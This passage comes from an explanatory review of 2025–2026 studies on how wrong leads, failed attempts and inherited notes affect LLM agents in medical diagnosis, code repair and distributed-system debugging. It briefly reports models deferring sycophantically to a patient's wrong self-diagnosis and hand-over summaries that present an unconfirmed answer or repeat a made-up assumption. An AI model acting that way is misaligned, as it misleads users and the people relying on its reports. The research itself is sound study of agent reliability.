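| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
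| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 14.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with a biased patient. The share of wrong answers that matched the patient's belief ranged from 46.7 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one third that random errors would produce. That baseline is probably too low, because they chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's belief, and a model might well have picked it anyway. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence.

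The last column of the table comes from a test in which one of the six models interviewed the patient and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, read the record and made the diagnosis. When o1-mini did both jobs, a biased patient lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 87.2 to 85.1 per cent. When the other models did the interviews, its accuracy fell by 5.5 to 14.8 points. Part of the damage therefore occurred in the interview. The interviewer may have asked about the wrong things, or its remarks in the record may have influenced o1-mini's diagnosis.

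The best of three instructions to the interviewing model, which told it to consider all relevant medical aspects, raised accuracy with biased patients by only 2.5 to 5.5 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to anchoring on the patient's self-diagnosis, possibly strengthened by sycophancy, but their experiment cannot separate these from the effect of selective emphasis. They describe their patient as a stress test, since real patients are often less fixed in their views. All the models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to 2026 models.

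### Wrong and right leads in bug reports

The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is a bug report with a wrong location attached. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) ran a repair agent on 500 Python issues and 854 Java bugs, with and without a list of suspicious locations from a fault localization tool. They tested six tools, three for each language, and three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

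Some lists named none of the files that the developers' fix had changed. Depending on the model and tool, the agents began with a listed file in 34.5 to 100 per cent of these cases. Luna later reached one of the right files in 67 to 91 per cent of the runs that started with a wrong file, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in only 35 to 49 per cent of its Java runs.

Agents that reach the right file don't always repair the bug. When the list had no correct location for a bug, the repair rate fell in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and tool. The worst result was for Luna with the OrcaLoca tool, where the rate fell from 60.4 to 48.1 per cent over 106 bugs. Shi and colleagues ran each case only once, so the individual figures are noisy, but the direction is fairly consistent.

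Luna's worst loss here is 12.3 points, compared with 43.5 in the search experiment. A repair agent has more ways to discover a mistake because it can read the failing test, follow function calls, and run the code after an edit. The wrong lead also came from a tool, so the agent had no user's opinion to defer to. A user who insisted on the wrong file might do more harm.

Shi and colleagues also tested correct leads. Luna repaired 73.4 per cent of the Python bugs without help, 76.2 per cent when given the faulty function or class, 77.8 per cent when given a description of the cause, and 80.0 per cent with both. When the experimenters had removed the location clues from the reports, both leads together raised the rate from 68.4 to 81.4 per cent and nearly halved the tokens used. The gain was smaller on 221 bugs with larger fixes, from 50.2 to 52.9 per cent. The descriptions of the cause were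 better than most users' guesses because an agent that had seen the developers' fix wrote them.

Real bug reports can also contain good guesses. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, compared 114 suggested fixes from bug reports with the fixes developers eventually made. They judged 68 complete, 29 partial, 13 valid alternatives and only 4 misleading. They then deleted the suggestions from 65 detailed reports and ran three models on the shortened versions. Deleting the suggestions reduced the odds of a successful repair to 0.65 times their previous value. Deleting the location clues as well reduced them to 0.42 times, which would lower a 50 per cent chance of repair to about 30 per cent. The cost per attempt rose by 3 to 39 per cent, although the reports were shorter. The benefit came from complete suggestions, and deleting partial ones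 made no difference.

Few of the suggestions in these reports are misleading, so an agent does well to take them seriously. But the reports come from a benchmark of issues that developers had already fixed and people had checked for quality. A hurried message during an outage may contain many more wrong guesses.

### Where wrong suspicions come from

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers each spend an hour on their own projects with an AI assistant of their choice. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, labelled each one for bias, and found signs of it in 56.4 per cent of the 808 actions that involved the assistant. The labels depend on the researchers' judgement of what people were thinking, so the examples are more useful here than the percentage.

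One developer copied file-reading code from ChatGPT into an online notebook and got an error. She blamed the notebook environment and ran copies of the same code several times before she noticed that the file path was wrong. If she had asked an agent for help at that point, she would probably have told it that the environment was broken. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern fixation, which means holding to an initial assumption despite evidence against it. The developers later undid or discarded 43.4 per cent of the assistant-related actions in this category, compared with 29.5 per cent of all assistant-related actions.

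An assistant can also give its user a wrong suspicion. Another developer got a faulty answer from ChatGPT while debugging and became sceptical of its later suggestions. When it eventually gave the correct answer, he dismissed it as another faulty one. If he had then given a new agent the bug and a list of what he had ruled out, the list could have included the real cause.

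## What do failed attempts and notes from earlier work do to the next attempt?

Agents often take over work that someone else has started, so their initial context may include a list of earlier searches, a patch that failed its tests, or a note on which causes a colleague has ruled out. In several experiments, such records hurt performance, even though the agent could see from them what not to repeat. Some agents kept searching where earlier searches had found nothing, and models that saw a wrong solution often produced another one like it. The effect was severe in some small models and slight in the strongest ones tested.

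### Ten searches down a dead end

Xiao and Yu built worlds in which an agent needs four documents to reach the answer. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The four documents cover the event, the delegation that supplied its curator, the curator's life, and the founding of Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents leads from the organising committee to Meridian Analytics and never reaches the answer.

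Before the agent's first action, the harness added ten searches along the wrong chain and their results to the agent's context, as though the agent had made those searches. A message then asked the agent to continue where it had left off. A run counted as a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returned a page on which most documents belonged to the right route.

Any long history might distract a model, so the experimenters also wrote a neutral one. It had the same number of searches and results and almost the same length, but covered irrelevant documents from the same world. Let p₀ be the switching rate with no history, p_N the rate with the neutral history and p_D the rate with the dead end. Then:

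p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Qwen3-Next switched in 100 per cent of worlds with no history, 87 per cent with the neutral history and 23.5 per cent with the dead end. Having any history at all therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. Much of the drop appeared with only two dead-end steps.

The other models did much better. All of them switched in every world when they had no history or a neutral one. After the dead end, the switching rate fell to about 83 per cent for GLM-5, 85 per cent for Opus 5, and between 92 and 97 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the two Sonnet models and the two GPT-5.6 models. MiniMax M2.5, the model that document order affected most, still switched every time. The test left out Fable 5 because its safety layer blocks invented tool histories.

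The request to continue from where it had left off may explain part of Qwen3-Next's result. An agent that takes the request literally will keep investigating the organising committee after a dead-end history, while the neutral history gives it no earlier lead to continue. Repeating the test with a message that only restates the question would show how much of the drop comes from following the request.

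Xiao and Yu named this experiment after the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing course because they have already invested in it. If agents had the same weakness, they should persist more with their own work than with someone else's. To test this, Xiao and Yu gave agents identical dead-end steps as written notes, labelled either as the agent's own work so far or as a previous assistant's notes. They detected no difference in any of the ten models. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after the other assistant's notes, but this difference was not statistically reliable and was the opposite of a sunk-cost effect. These results give no reason to expect a new agent to be more sceptical of inherited notes than the agent that wrote them.

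In both versions of the notes, the agent had not done the work itself. A further test let agents run their own searches but rigged the first five to favour the dead end. Among runs that went on to an unrigged search, at least 77 per cent switched in every model except Haiku 4.5, where 49 per cent did. But only 12.5 per cent of Qwen3-Next's runs and 21.5 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's reached an unrigged search, compared with 99.5 per cent of Opus 5's. The test is therefore weak evidence of how readily most of these agents abandon a failed search of their own.

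### What a wrong draft does to the next solution

A failed attempt can also be a complete but wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of contest mathematics, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a code-reasoning test, and the Game of 24 number puzzle. Each model attempted the problems first without any drafts in the prompt, then with one or two wrong drafts. The prompt with drafts included instructions to check each draft step by step, judge whether it was correct, and write a correct solution if it was wrong.

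The drafts came from the three best open models on each task, so their mistakes were plausible. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts. The mathematics figures are simple averages over the four contests.

| Model | Contest mathematics, % | Game of 24, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 → 92.8 → 93.8 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 → 94.0 → 94.2 | not tested |
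| GPT-5 | 86.0 → 83.1 → 82.8 | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 → 61.6 → 57.4 | 79.5 → 56.7 → 51.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9 → 48.9 → 47.2 | 75.4 → 46.0 → 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 → 46.8 → 44.6 | 77.3 → 56.9 → 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 → 36.2 → 35.7 | 78.5 → 43.4 → 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 → 17.5 → 21.1 | 78.3 → 41.6 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 → 26.8 → 22.8 | 76.3 → 32.9 → 23.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 17.7 → 8.0 → 7.3 | 40.7 → 15.6 → 8.5 |
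| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 11.0 → 6.8 → 6.9 | 35.3 → 5.4 → 3.4 |

Cheng and colleagues call this loss contextual drag. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics after one wrong draft, and more on the puzzle. GPT-5 and the Gemini models lost only about 2 to 3 points. In the published results, the two Gemini models have clean scores that are identical to two decimal places on three of the four contests, so one of those rows may contain a copying error.

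The team kept only the 60 of 120 contest problems that the three drafting models had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. The losses would probably be smaller on a full set, where some problems are so easy that a bad draft does no harm and others are so hard that there is no accuracy to lose. But people mostly retry problems of intermediate difficulty, so the selection matches practical use fairly well. All the models date from 2025.

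Some reliance on the drafts was reasonable, since a weak model was often given a stronger one's work. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy a good deal. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, averaged 73.4 per cent on the contests with a correct draft and 50.7 per cent with none. But it could not reliably tell correct drafts from incorrect ones.

### Measuring how closely a new answer follows the old one

A drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model made the same kind of mistake as the draft, because the model might just have been distracted. The Game of 24 allows a more direct test. The player gets four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where the branches join.

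Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into another, where a change relabels, removes or inserts one item. Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is (3 + 4) × (8 − 6), which makes 14. Here are two correct answers:

- (3 × 4) × (8 − 6) is at distance 1 from the draft, because changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign is enough.
- 3 × (6 + 8 ÷ 4) is at distance 5. Three items need new labels (4 becomes 6, 6 becomes 4, and the minus sign becomes a division sign), one plus sign has to go, and another has to come in elsewhere.

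Both answers are right, so a short distance between them isn't a fault in itself. To see whether the draft shortens that distance, Cheng and colleagues compared each draft with answers the model wrote without seeing it and answers it wrote after seeing it. The answers written after seeing the draft were noticeably closer to it. The original prompt allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, but removing that permission did not close the gap.

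In a debugging session, the equivalent would be an agent that reads a failed patch to the token refresh code and writes a different patch to the same function. The agent avoids the old mistake but still assumes that the fault is in that function.

### Why it isn't enough to label a draft as wrong

To test whether models go astray because they trust the draft, the team warned them repeatedly, in capitals, that its final answer was incorrect. They also ran a version without the request to check the draft. The table gives average accuracy on the four contests when models were given one wrong draft.

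| Model | No draft, % | Draft, with a request to check it, % | Draft, with no request to check it, % | Draft labelled wrong, with a request to check it, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9 | 48.9 | 47.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 53.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 44.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 40.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 33.5 |

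The label recovered roughly half to two thirds of the loss in the Nemotron and Qwen models. It barely helped GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B worse. A model that knows a draft is wrong can ignore it and do as well as it would without the draft, so the remaining loss is an error by the model and not the result of reasonable trust in the draft.

For GPT-OSS-20B, which Cheng and colleagues use as their example of severe drag, most of the lost points on these problems seem to come from the request to check the draft, not from the draft alone. The model lost 33 points with that request and about 11 without it. The request made little difference to the other models' contest scores, except for GPT-OSS-120B's. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nemotron-32B did better when asked to check.

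A label has a limited effect partly because it covers the final answer and not the steps. A wrong solution may contain nine sound steps and one bad one, and the model still has to find the bad one. A label is more useful on multiple-choice questions because it rules out an option. With labelled drafts, five of the six models beat their clean scores on a general knowledge set by 4 to 13 points, though none did so on GPQA.

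Another likely reason is that the draft stays in the context, and language models tend to copy what is there. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in agents built on small models. After a tool call failed, the most probable next action was often to repeat it, although that call had never been the most probable action before. The correct call, which usually differed from the failed one by a single name or value, also became more probable after the failure, but by a smaller amount. Cheng and colleagues suspect a similar tendency to reuse patterns from the context, but they did not look inside their models to check.

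Finding the error itself doesn't always help a model either. In runs where the model correctly judged the draft to be wrong, Nemotron-7B beat its clean score on all four contests, but GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 51.9 to 28.5 per cent on one of them. This comparison favours the models, because a run that catches the error is probably better in other ways too.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put mistakes by the user or the assistant into the conversation before GPQA questions. In seven open models, more than 75 per cent of the wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes. If errors were random, a wrong answer to a four-option question would repeat a single earlier mistake a third of the time, and more often if there were several. The models also gave less varied answers across 50 attempts, so they looked more certain. The paper reports similar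 trends for coding mistakes in proprietary models. Xiao and Yu's dead-end test is the better guide to specific 2026 models, and it found a small effect in most of them.

### Cleaning the context or training the model

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the second, it wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, kept only the draft steps that fitted the plan, and then solved the problem.

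Filtering worked better than revising on GPQA. Qwen3-32B scored 57.6 per cent with no draft, 22.7 with a wrong draft, 27.0 after revising it and 58.4 after filtering it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same four scores were 58.2, 38.2, 46.9 and 54.9. Filtering probably works better because the model writes the plan before the draft can influence it. On the code task, filtering did better for three models and revising for the other three. Either method at least doubles the cost, and neither reliably beats deleting the draft, which adds no cost, so cleaning a draft is worth considering only when it may contain something useful.

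The team also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. They built 40,000 examples in which the model rejects a wrong draft and then solves the problem as if it had never seen one, and another 40,000 in which it accepts a correct draft and reuses the answer. Average contest accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.7 to 27.1 per cent, still far below the clean score of 50.7. With a correct draft, accuracy fell from 73.4 to 48.4 per cent.

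If a proportion p of drafts are correct, the training changes average accuracy by

9.4(1 − p) − 25.0p

points, which is positive only when p is below about 0.27. The trade is a good one after a patch has failed its tests, since p is then close to zero. It is a poor one for an agent that receives a colleague's mostly sound work. The untrained model also did better than the trained one, at 40.1 per cent, when the prompt simply left out the request to check. The simpler change to the prompt may therefore be the better remedy for this particular model.

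### Whether to continue or restart

When an attempt fails, a developer can let the agent continue in the same conversation or clear it and begin again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model wrote a function, saw the errors from its tests, and tried again, up to six attempts in all. They described the falling success of later attempts with an exponential curve:

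E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt, t is the number of debugging attempts since, and λ is the rate of decay. The number of attempts before effectiveness has dropped by θ per cent is

t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

For Llama 3.1 8B, the decay rate λ was about 1.11, so debugging effectiveness halves after 0.62 attempts and falls by 80 per cent after 1.44. Rounded up to whole attempts, that means restarting after one attempt for the 50 per cent threshold and after two for the 80 per cent threshold.

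The decay could occur even if old attempts did not harm new ones, because the easy problems tend to be solved first. For example, a model with no memory between attempts might solve each of 50 easy problems 80 per cent of the time and each of 50 hard ones 10 per cent of the time. On average, it would solve 45 per cent of the problems on the first attempt, 23 per cent of the remainder on the second and 13 per cent of what is left on the third.

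The restart experiment is better evidence because it kept the limit of six attempts. At the chosen point, the harness deleted the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. Average accuracy across nine models was 81.2 per cent without a restart, 85.2 per cent with a restart at the 50 per cent point, and 84.7 per cent with one at the 80 per cent point. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6 to 82.3 per cent with the earlier restart. Two models each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart.

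These are mostly small, older models, and the task is now too easy to be informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and essentially all of them by the second, which left almost no failures on which to test a restart. Restarting also lost little, because the whole problem fitted in a short prompt. An agent that has spent an hour reading logs would lose much more. If a clean attempt succeeds with probability f, a continued one succeeds with probability c, and the clean one takes r times as much work, restarting yields more successes for the same work when f / r is greater than c. Adnan and Kuhn show that f can exceed c for some models on short problems, where r was about 1 or less, but r may be well above 1 on a large system.

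Choosing when to restart is also hard. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared how closely successful and failed runs followed a task's canonical path of tool calls. The two groups showed no statistically reliable difference in the first half of the run. A gap appeared at the three-quarter point and grew by the end, which suggests gradual drift rather than a single mistake at the start. If debugging runs behave the same way, an early check on an agent's tool calls would miss many of the runs that need a restart.

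Clearing the conversation leaves the failed attempt's edits in the files. *SWE-Residual* (2026) separates the effect of these edits from that of the conversation by giving the same agent the same task twice, once in the original code and once in code that another agent has changed and wrongly submitted as finished. The paper also describes an earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, in which an agent takes over the environment left by a weaker agent's failed run. Extra context from the failed attempt could make recovery worse. A clean restart should therefore begin by restoring the files, unless some of the edits are worth keeping.

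### What to write in the notes

An agent's next stage starts from a summary when a team restarts it but wants to keep some of what it has learned, or when a harness has to shorten a conversation that has outgrown the context window. The wording of that summary can determine the outcome.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes one such case. An agent trying to identify a school found a candidate, Emmanuel College, that matched two clues and contradicted two others. The original agent did not accept it and searched for 31 more actions. Twelve models then each summarised the work up to the point where the candidate appeared, and an agent continued from each summary. With ten of the twelve summaries, most continuations stopped early and submitted a wrong answer, after 2 to 22 actions. The two fastest failures began from summaries that presented the candidate as the answer or explained away the clues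 against it.

Only two of the twelve summaries kept other candidates open and led to the right answer, and with one of them the agent found a web page that reproduced the question. All twelve also repeated the assumption that the school was in a gold-rush town, which the original agent had made up. This is a single case, so it shows how a summary can mislead an agent but not how often this happens.

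A more careful note would separate what the agent observed from what it concluded. In the login example, the agent could write "checked the clock on server 1 only, and it was correct" instead of "server clocks ruled out", which excludes the real cause. The next agent would then still be free to check server 2. This is sensible practice, but it may not fully remove the influence of earlier work, because the dead-end history that held Qwen3-Next back contained only searches and their results, with no conclusions.

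## Do agents debugging real systems stick to their first explanation?

Agents debugging real systems sometimes stick to their first explanation. In several documented cases, they followed a bug report into the wrong part of a large program and never looked elsewhere. How often this happens is harder to determine, because agents also stick to their first explanation when it is right. Xiao and Yu could plant material they knew to be wrong, but nobody controls the starting material for real faults. The evidence therefore comes from comparing different bugs, comparing repeated runs on the same bug, and reading trajectories.

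### 120 failures in distributed systems

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 past failures from 11 distributed systems, including Kafka, Kubernetes and Elasticsearch. Distributed systems are programs that run on many machines and have to keep them in agreement. Their faults are hard to trace because a mistake on one machine may first show up on another.

The agent's initial context consists of the bug report's title and description, any attached logs or other files, and instructions to diagnose the fault without repairing it. The agent can also search the code as it stood before the fix. The team removed later comments that gave away the cause. It also removed later versions of the code, because some agents in early tests had searched the project's history and found the fix.

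An agent answers with a list of code blocks, each with a file, a function, and a first and last line. Three people had already studied the developers' fix for each failure and marked the blocks that caused it. The median block is only four lines long, and 55 of the 120 failures have more than one. The main score is block coverage:

block coverage = marked blocks that the diagnosis reaches / all marked blocks

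Each agent attempts each bug three times. An attempt's score is the share of the bug's marked blocks that it reaches, and the bug's score is the average of the three attempts. For example, if a bug has two marked blocks and the attempts reach two, one and one of them, the attempts score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the bug scores 0.67. The overall score is the average over the 120 bugs. Jiang and colleagues call a bug flaky for a given agent if its scores on the three attempts differ by more than 0.2, as in this example.

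The table shows five of the 13 models the team ran on Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal harness in which the model works through a command line. The fourth column uses the best of the three attempts on each bug, and picking the best attempt requires knowing the correct answer.

| Model | File coverage, % | Block coverage, % (95% interval) | Best of three attempts, % | Flaky bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 72.6 (65.7 to 79.3) | 76.5 | 14 |
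| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5 | 71.8 (65.2 to 78.2) | 78.4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2 | 70.0 (63.1 to 76.7) | 76.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 66.6 (59.7 to 73.4) | 73.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7 | 59.5 (51.7 to 67.1) | 64.3 | 19 |

The top models are too close together to rank. All of them often found the right file but missed the faulty lines in it. They also named a good deal of code that was not faulty. Astra listed 3.3 blocks of code per diagnosis, and only 46 per cent of its blocks were correct.

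A low score usually means a bad diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that had scored zero, without looking at the scores. Nine rested on a wrong hypothesis, five were superficial or incomplete, and two left out the decisive link. The other four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different point at which a developer could have intervened. In some of the 11 cases without a plainly wrong hypothesis, the agent seems to have stopped too soon.

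### When the report names the faulty code

Scores depended heavily on what the bug report contained. The next table covers the 58 bugs that had no usable stack trace (the list of functions running when a program failed) and whose reports named either a faulty method or none of the faulty code.

| Report | Bugs | GPT-5.2-Codex, block coverage % | GPT-6 Astra, block coverage % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a faulty method | 16 | 82.8 | 94.8 |
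| Names no faulty method, file or class | 42 | 44.9 | 65.6 |

The gap has narrowed from 37.9 points for the older model to 29.2 for Astra, but it is still large. For seven other bugs, the stack trace began in a different component from the fault, and the report named none of the faulty code. On these, 12 of the 17 model-harness combinations scored below 40 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the report shapes the final diagnosis and that agents have limited ability to revise early hypotheses. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second does not follow from the comparison. Even an agent that revised its hypotheses perfectly would do better when given the method's name, because the name is good evidence and saves most of the search.

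The two groups also contain different bugs. Users can name the faulty method more easily when the fault lies close to its symptoms, so reports that name no faulty code may describe harder bugs. Difficulty seems to matter in this benchmark, since GPT-5.4's coverage was somewhat lower on bugs that developers had taken longer to resolve (a correlation of −0.24, after controlling for the system and the age of the bug). To separate the effect of the clue from difficulty, an experimenter would have to remove the name from a report and test the same bug again. When Bruno and colleagues made this sort of change to bug reports for repair agents, the odds of a successful repair fell. The clue itself therefore probably accounts for some of the gap in DistDebug-Bench.

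The reports that name none of the faulty code are also a mixed group. Of the 120 reports, 96 contain at least one code identifier, but 50 contain no identifiers from the faulty code, so at least 26 must name only other code. An agent that reads one of these is pointed to the wrong code and may do worse than an agent with no lead at all. The published scores do not separate these reports from those that name no code.

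### Two ZooKeeper failures

ZooKeeper is a service that keeps the same small database on several servers. One server is the leader, and a change takes effect once a majority of the servers, called a quorum, has it. The report for the failure ZooKeeper-2845 describes this sequence:

1. The leader, server C, writes a change to its own disk.
2. Servers A and B restart before they receive the change.
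3. A and B form a new quorum without C.
4. C restarts and replays the change from its disk.
5. C now holds an item that A and B do not have.

The report discusses leader election and server synchronization at length, and the code for both is in "server/quorum". But the main fault is one directory up, in ZooKeeperServer.java. An earlier change, meant to make elections faster, had stopped servers from clearing their in-memory database when they shut down. The old contents survived the restart and no longer matched the record on disk.

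Jiang and colleagues found that agents often searched only the quorum directory. A keyword search there can't return files outside it, so the agents kept finding code about elections and built a coherent but wrong account from it. This is the loop between suspicion and search terms, except that here the choice of directory filtered the results, not the choice of search terms.

Two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex began similarly, with searches for the retained database. The weaker one then searched for synchronization terms, read the code that loads and synchronizes the database, and attributed the fault to synchronization. The better one also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown function and found the fault. It was in effect looking for where the program should have cleared the old data. The report gave it reason to look for this, because the title mentions the retained database.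 The starting material therefore pointed to the real cause, though it pointed more prominently to elections.

The scoring of this case is slightly unclear. Most descriptions of the answer list only the shutdown function, but one excerpt from the answer key also lists a block inside the quorum directory. If that block counts, an agent that never left the directory could still have earned half the marks.

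In ZooKeeper-3769, the agents had server logs, and the decisive clue was a BufferUnderflowException in the first server's log. This error means the program tried to read more data from a message than the message contained. The agents opened this log early in both successful and failed attempts. They searched it for the word "Exception" in the successful attempts, whereas in the failed ones they read particular line numbers or searched for election-related terms, and found other, temporary errors.

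Two attempts by Tencent's model Hunyuan3 reached different diagnoses because they began with different searches. One searched the logs for election states, then turned to the code that manages connections between servers, and blamed message delivery, an answer that scored zero. The other searched for errors and exceptions, opened the loop that receives election messages, and named the faulty function. Searching for "Exception" finds many kinds of errors without committing the agent to a particular cause, while searching for election states helps mainly if the agent is already right about where to look.

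### Repeated runs on the same report

Hunyuan3's two attempts had the same initial context, so that context alone did not determine the result. Jiang and colleagues compared the first steps of three attempts on each bug by each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex. The first five commands differed for every bug, although even a trivial change to a command counted as a difference. The first source file differed for only 27 to 32 of the 120 bugs, depending on the model, so for roughly three quarters of the bugs the same report led to the same first file every time.

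Results varied more when the bug report said less about where the fault was. Among bugs without a stack trace, GPT-5.5 was flaky on 12 of the 42 whose reports named no faulty code and on 2 of the 16 whose reports named a faulty method. Jiang and colleagues argue that small differences in early commands send attempts into different parts of the program, where each settles on a local explanation. The ZooKeeper cases fit this account. The counts are weaker evidence for it, because an agent's scores can't vary much if they are all near the maximum.

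Choosing the best of three attempts raises Astra's coverage by only about 4 points and Opus 5.5's by 6.5, while both fall roughly 28 points short of full coverage. Unlucky first steps therefore explain only a small part of what these agents miss. In most of the remaining cases, the report may have misled all three attempts in the same way, or the bug may have been too hard for the model.

GPT-5.2-Codex's score also varied with the harness. It reached 59.5 per cent on Mini-SWE-Agent, 51.4 per cent on OpenCode and 49.9 per cent on Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex. However, it named more blocks per diagnosis on Mini-SWE-Agent (2.3, compared with 1.8 and 1.6), and naming more code is one way to reach more of the marked blocks, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that it investigated better there.

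### Does staying put cause failure?

Jiang and colleagues describe a failure they call tunnel vision, in which an agent commits early to a plausible local explanation and rarely recovers if its first searches miss the cause. To measure it, they took 124 runs with readable trajectories and noted the first two source files that each agent inspected. They count a run as a "late recovery" if none of the files in its final diagnosis is among those two. Only 26 of the 124 runs, or 21 per cent, met this condition, and only 9 of the 80 successful ones. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

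| Result | A final file was among the first two | All the final files came later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Failed | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| Total | 98 | 26 | 124 |

Successful runs stayed with their first files more often than failed runs did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if tunnel vision were the main cause of failure. Of the successful runs, 89 per cent ended with a file they had opened at the start, compared with 61 per cent of the failed runs. Runs that kept an early file succeeded 72 per cent of the time, and runs that ended elsewhere succeeded 35 per cent of the time.

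This doesn't show that staying with the first files is a good policy either. An agent opens the right file at once and has no reason to leave when the report names the faulty method, but if the report is vague or the bug is hard, it has to look further and is more likely to fail whatever it does. Both patterns would appear even if every agent were equally willing to change its mind. The term "late recovery" is also misleading for the 17 runs that moved on from their first files and still got the diagnosis wrong.

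First guesses are often good, which is another reason not to treat persistence as a fault. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the text of 66 reports that named neither the faulty file nor the faulty function. The model identified about 43 per cent of the faulty files without seeing the code, and 76 per cent with access to it.

The measure can also miss changes of mind. A diagnosis usually lists more than one block, and the run counts as having stayed if any of the listed files was among the first two. If an agent starts in the quorum directory, later finds the shutdown function, and lists both, it counts as having stayed even though it recovered from a wrong start. The counts also don't include how many runs started in the wrong place, which is needed to calculate how often agents recover.

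Few of these runs involve the strongest models. OpenCode produced 103 of the 124 runs, and Jiang and colleagues used that harness only with GPT-5.2-Codex, o4-mini and, in a side experiment, Qwen3.6 Max. No one has measured how often Astra or Opus 5.5 shows the tunnel vision seen in the ZooKeeper cases.

### Looking for the wrong turn inside a run

Files may be the wrong unit for this question. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,500 trajectories of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks. The choice of file was too coarse to separate successful runs from failed ones, but the choice of function and the way the agent finished the task separated them better. An agent can open the right file on its first step and then settle on the wrong function inside it, which a file-based measure would record as a good start. Shu and colleagues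 also found that bad habits, such as searching in circles, mainly marked out the harder tasks. Task difficulty affects the first-two-files measure in the same way.

Agents can also fail by wandering. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) covers 5,000 trajectories of agents diagnosing faults in microservices, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another. It reports that successful agents tended to stay among the services the fault had affected and to use the evidence they retrieved. Unsuccessful agents more often drifted away from those services or left decisive evidence unused. Whether an agent should move on depends on what it has found, so counting its moves can't show whether it was right to change course.

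*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses a more direct method, estimating the chance of success at every step by running repeated trials from that point. In one run on a spacing bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library, 9 of 32 trials from step 5 succeeded and none of 32 from step 6 did, so something at step 6 probably caused the failure. The agent had already confirmed the bug and read the relevant class. At step 6 it decided that GridSpec, a different part of the code, must handle the spacing, and went to look for it. The search itself was harmless, so the drop reflects the agent's commitment to a wrong hypothesis.

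Three AI judges who read the same trajectory put the mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The run had started going wrong 11 steps earlier, so a reviewer who waits for an explicit wrong diagnosis may intervene late. Recovery was still possible at step 17, as one of 16 trials from that step succeeded. Zero successes in 32 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 per cent.

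Three other runs in the same study show that failures don't all take this form:

- On a bug in the requests library, the agent decided that a security fix in Python explained the failure and wrote a script to test the idea. Successes fell from 6 of 16 trials to 2 of 24.
- On a bug in the algebra library SymPy, successes fell gradually, from 6 of 8 trials at step 5 to none of 16 at step 34, while the agent pursued an idea it had formed at step 7.
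- On a bug in the web framework Django, successes fell from 7 of 32 trials to 1 of 32 when a script that the agent had written produced an error trace.

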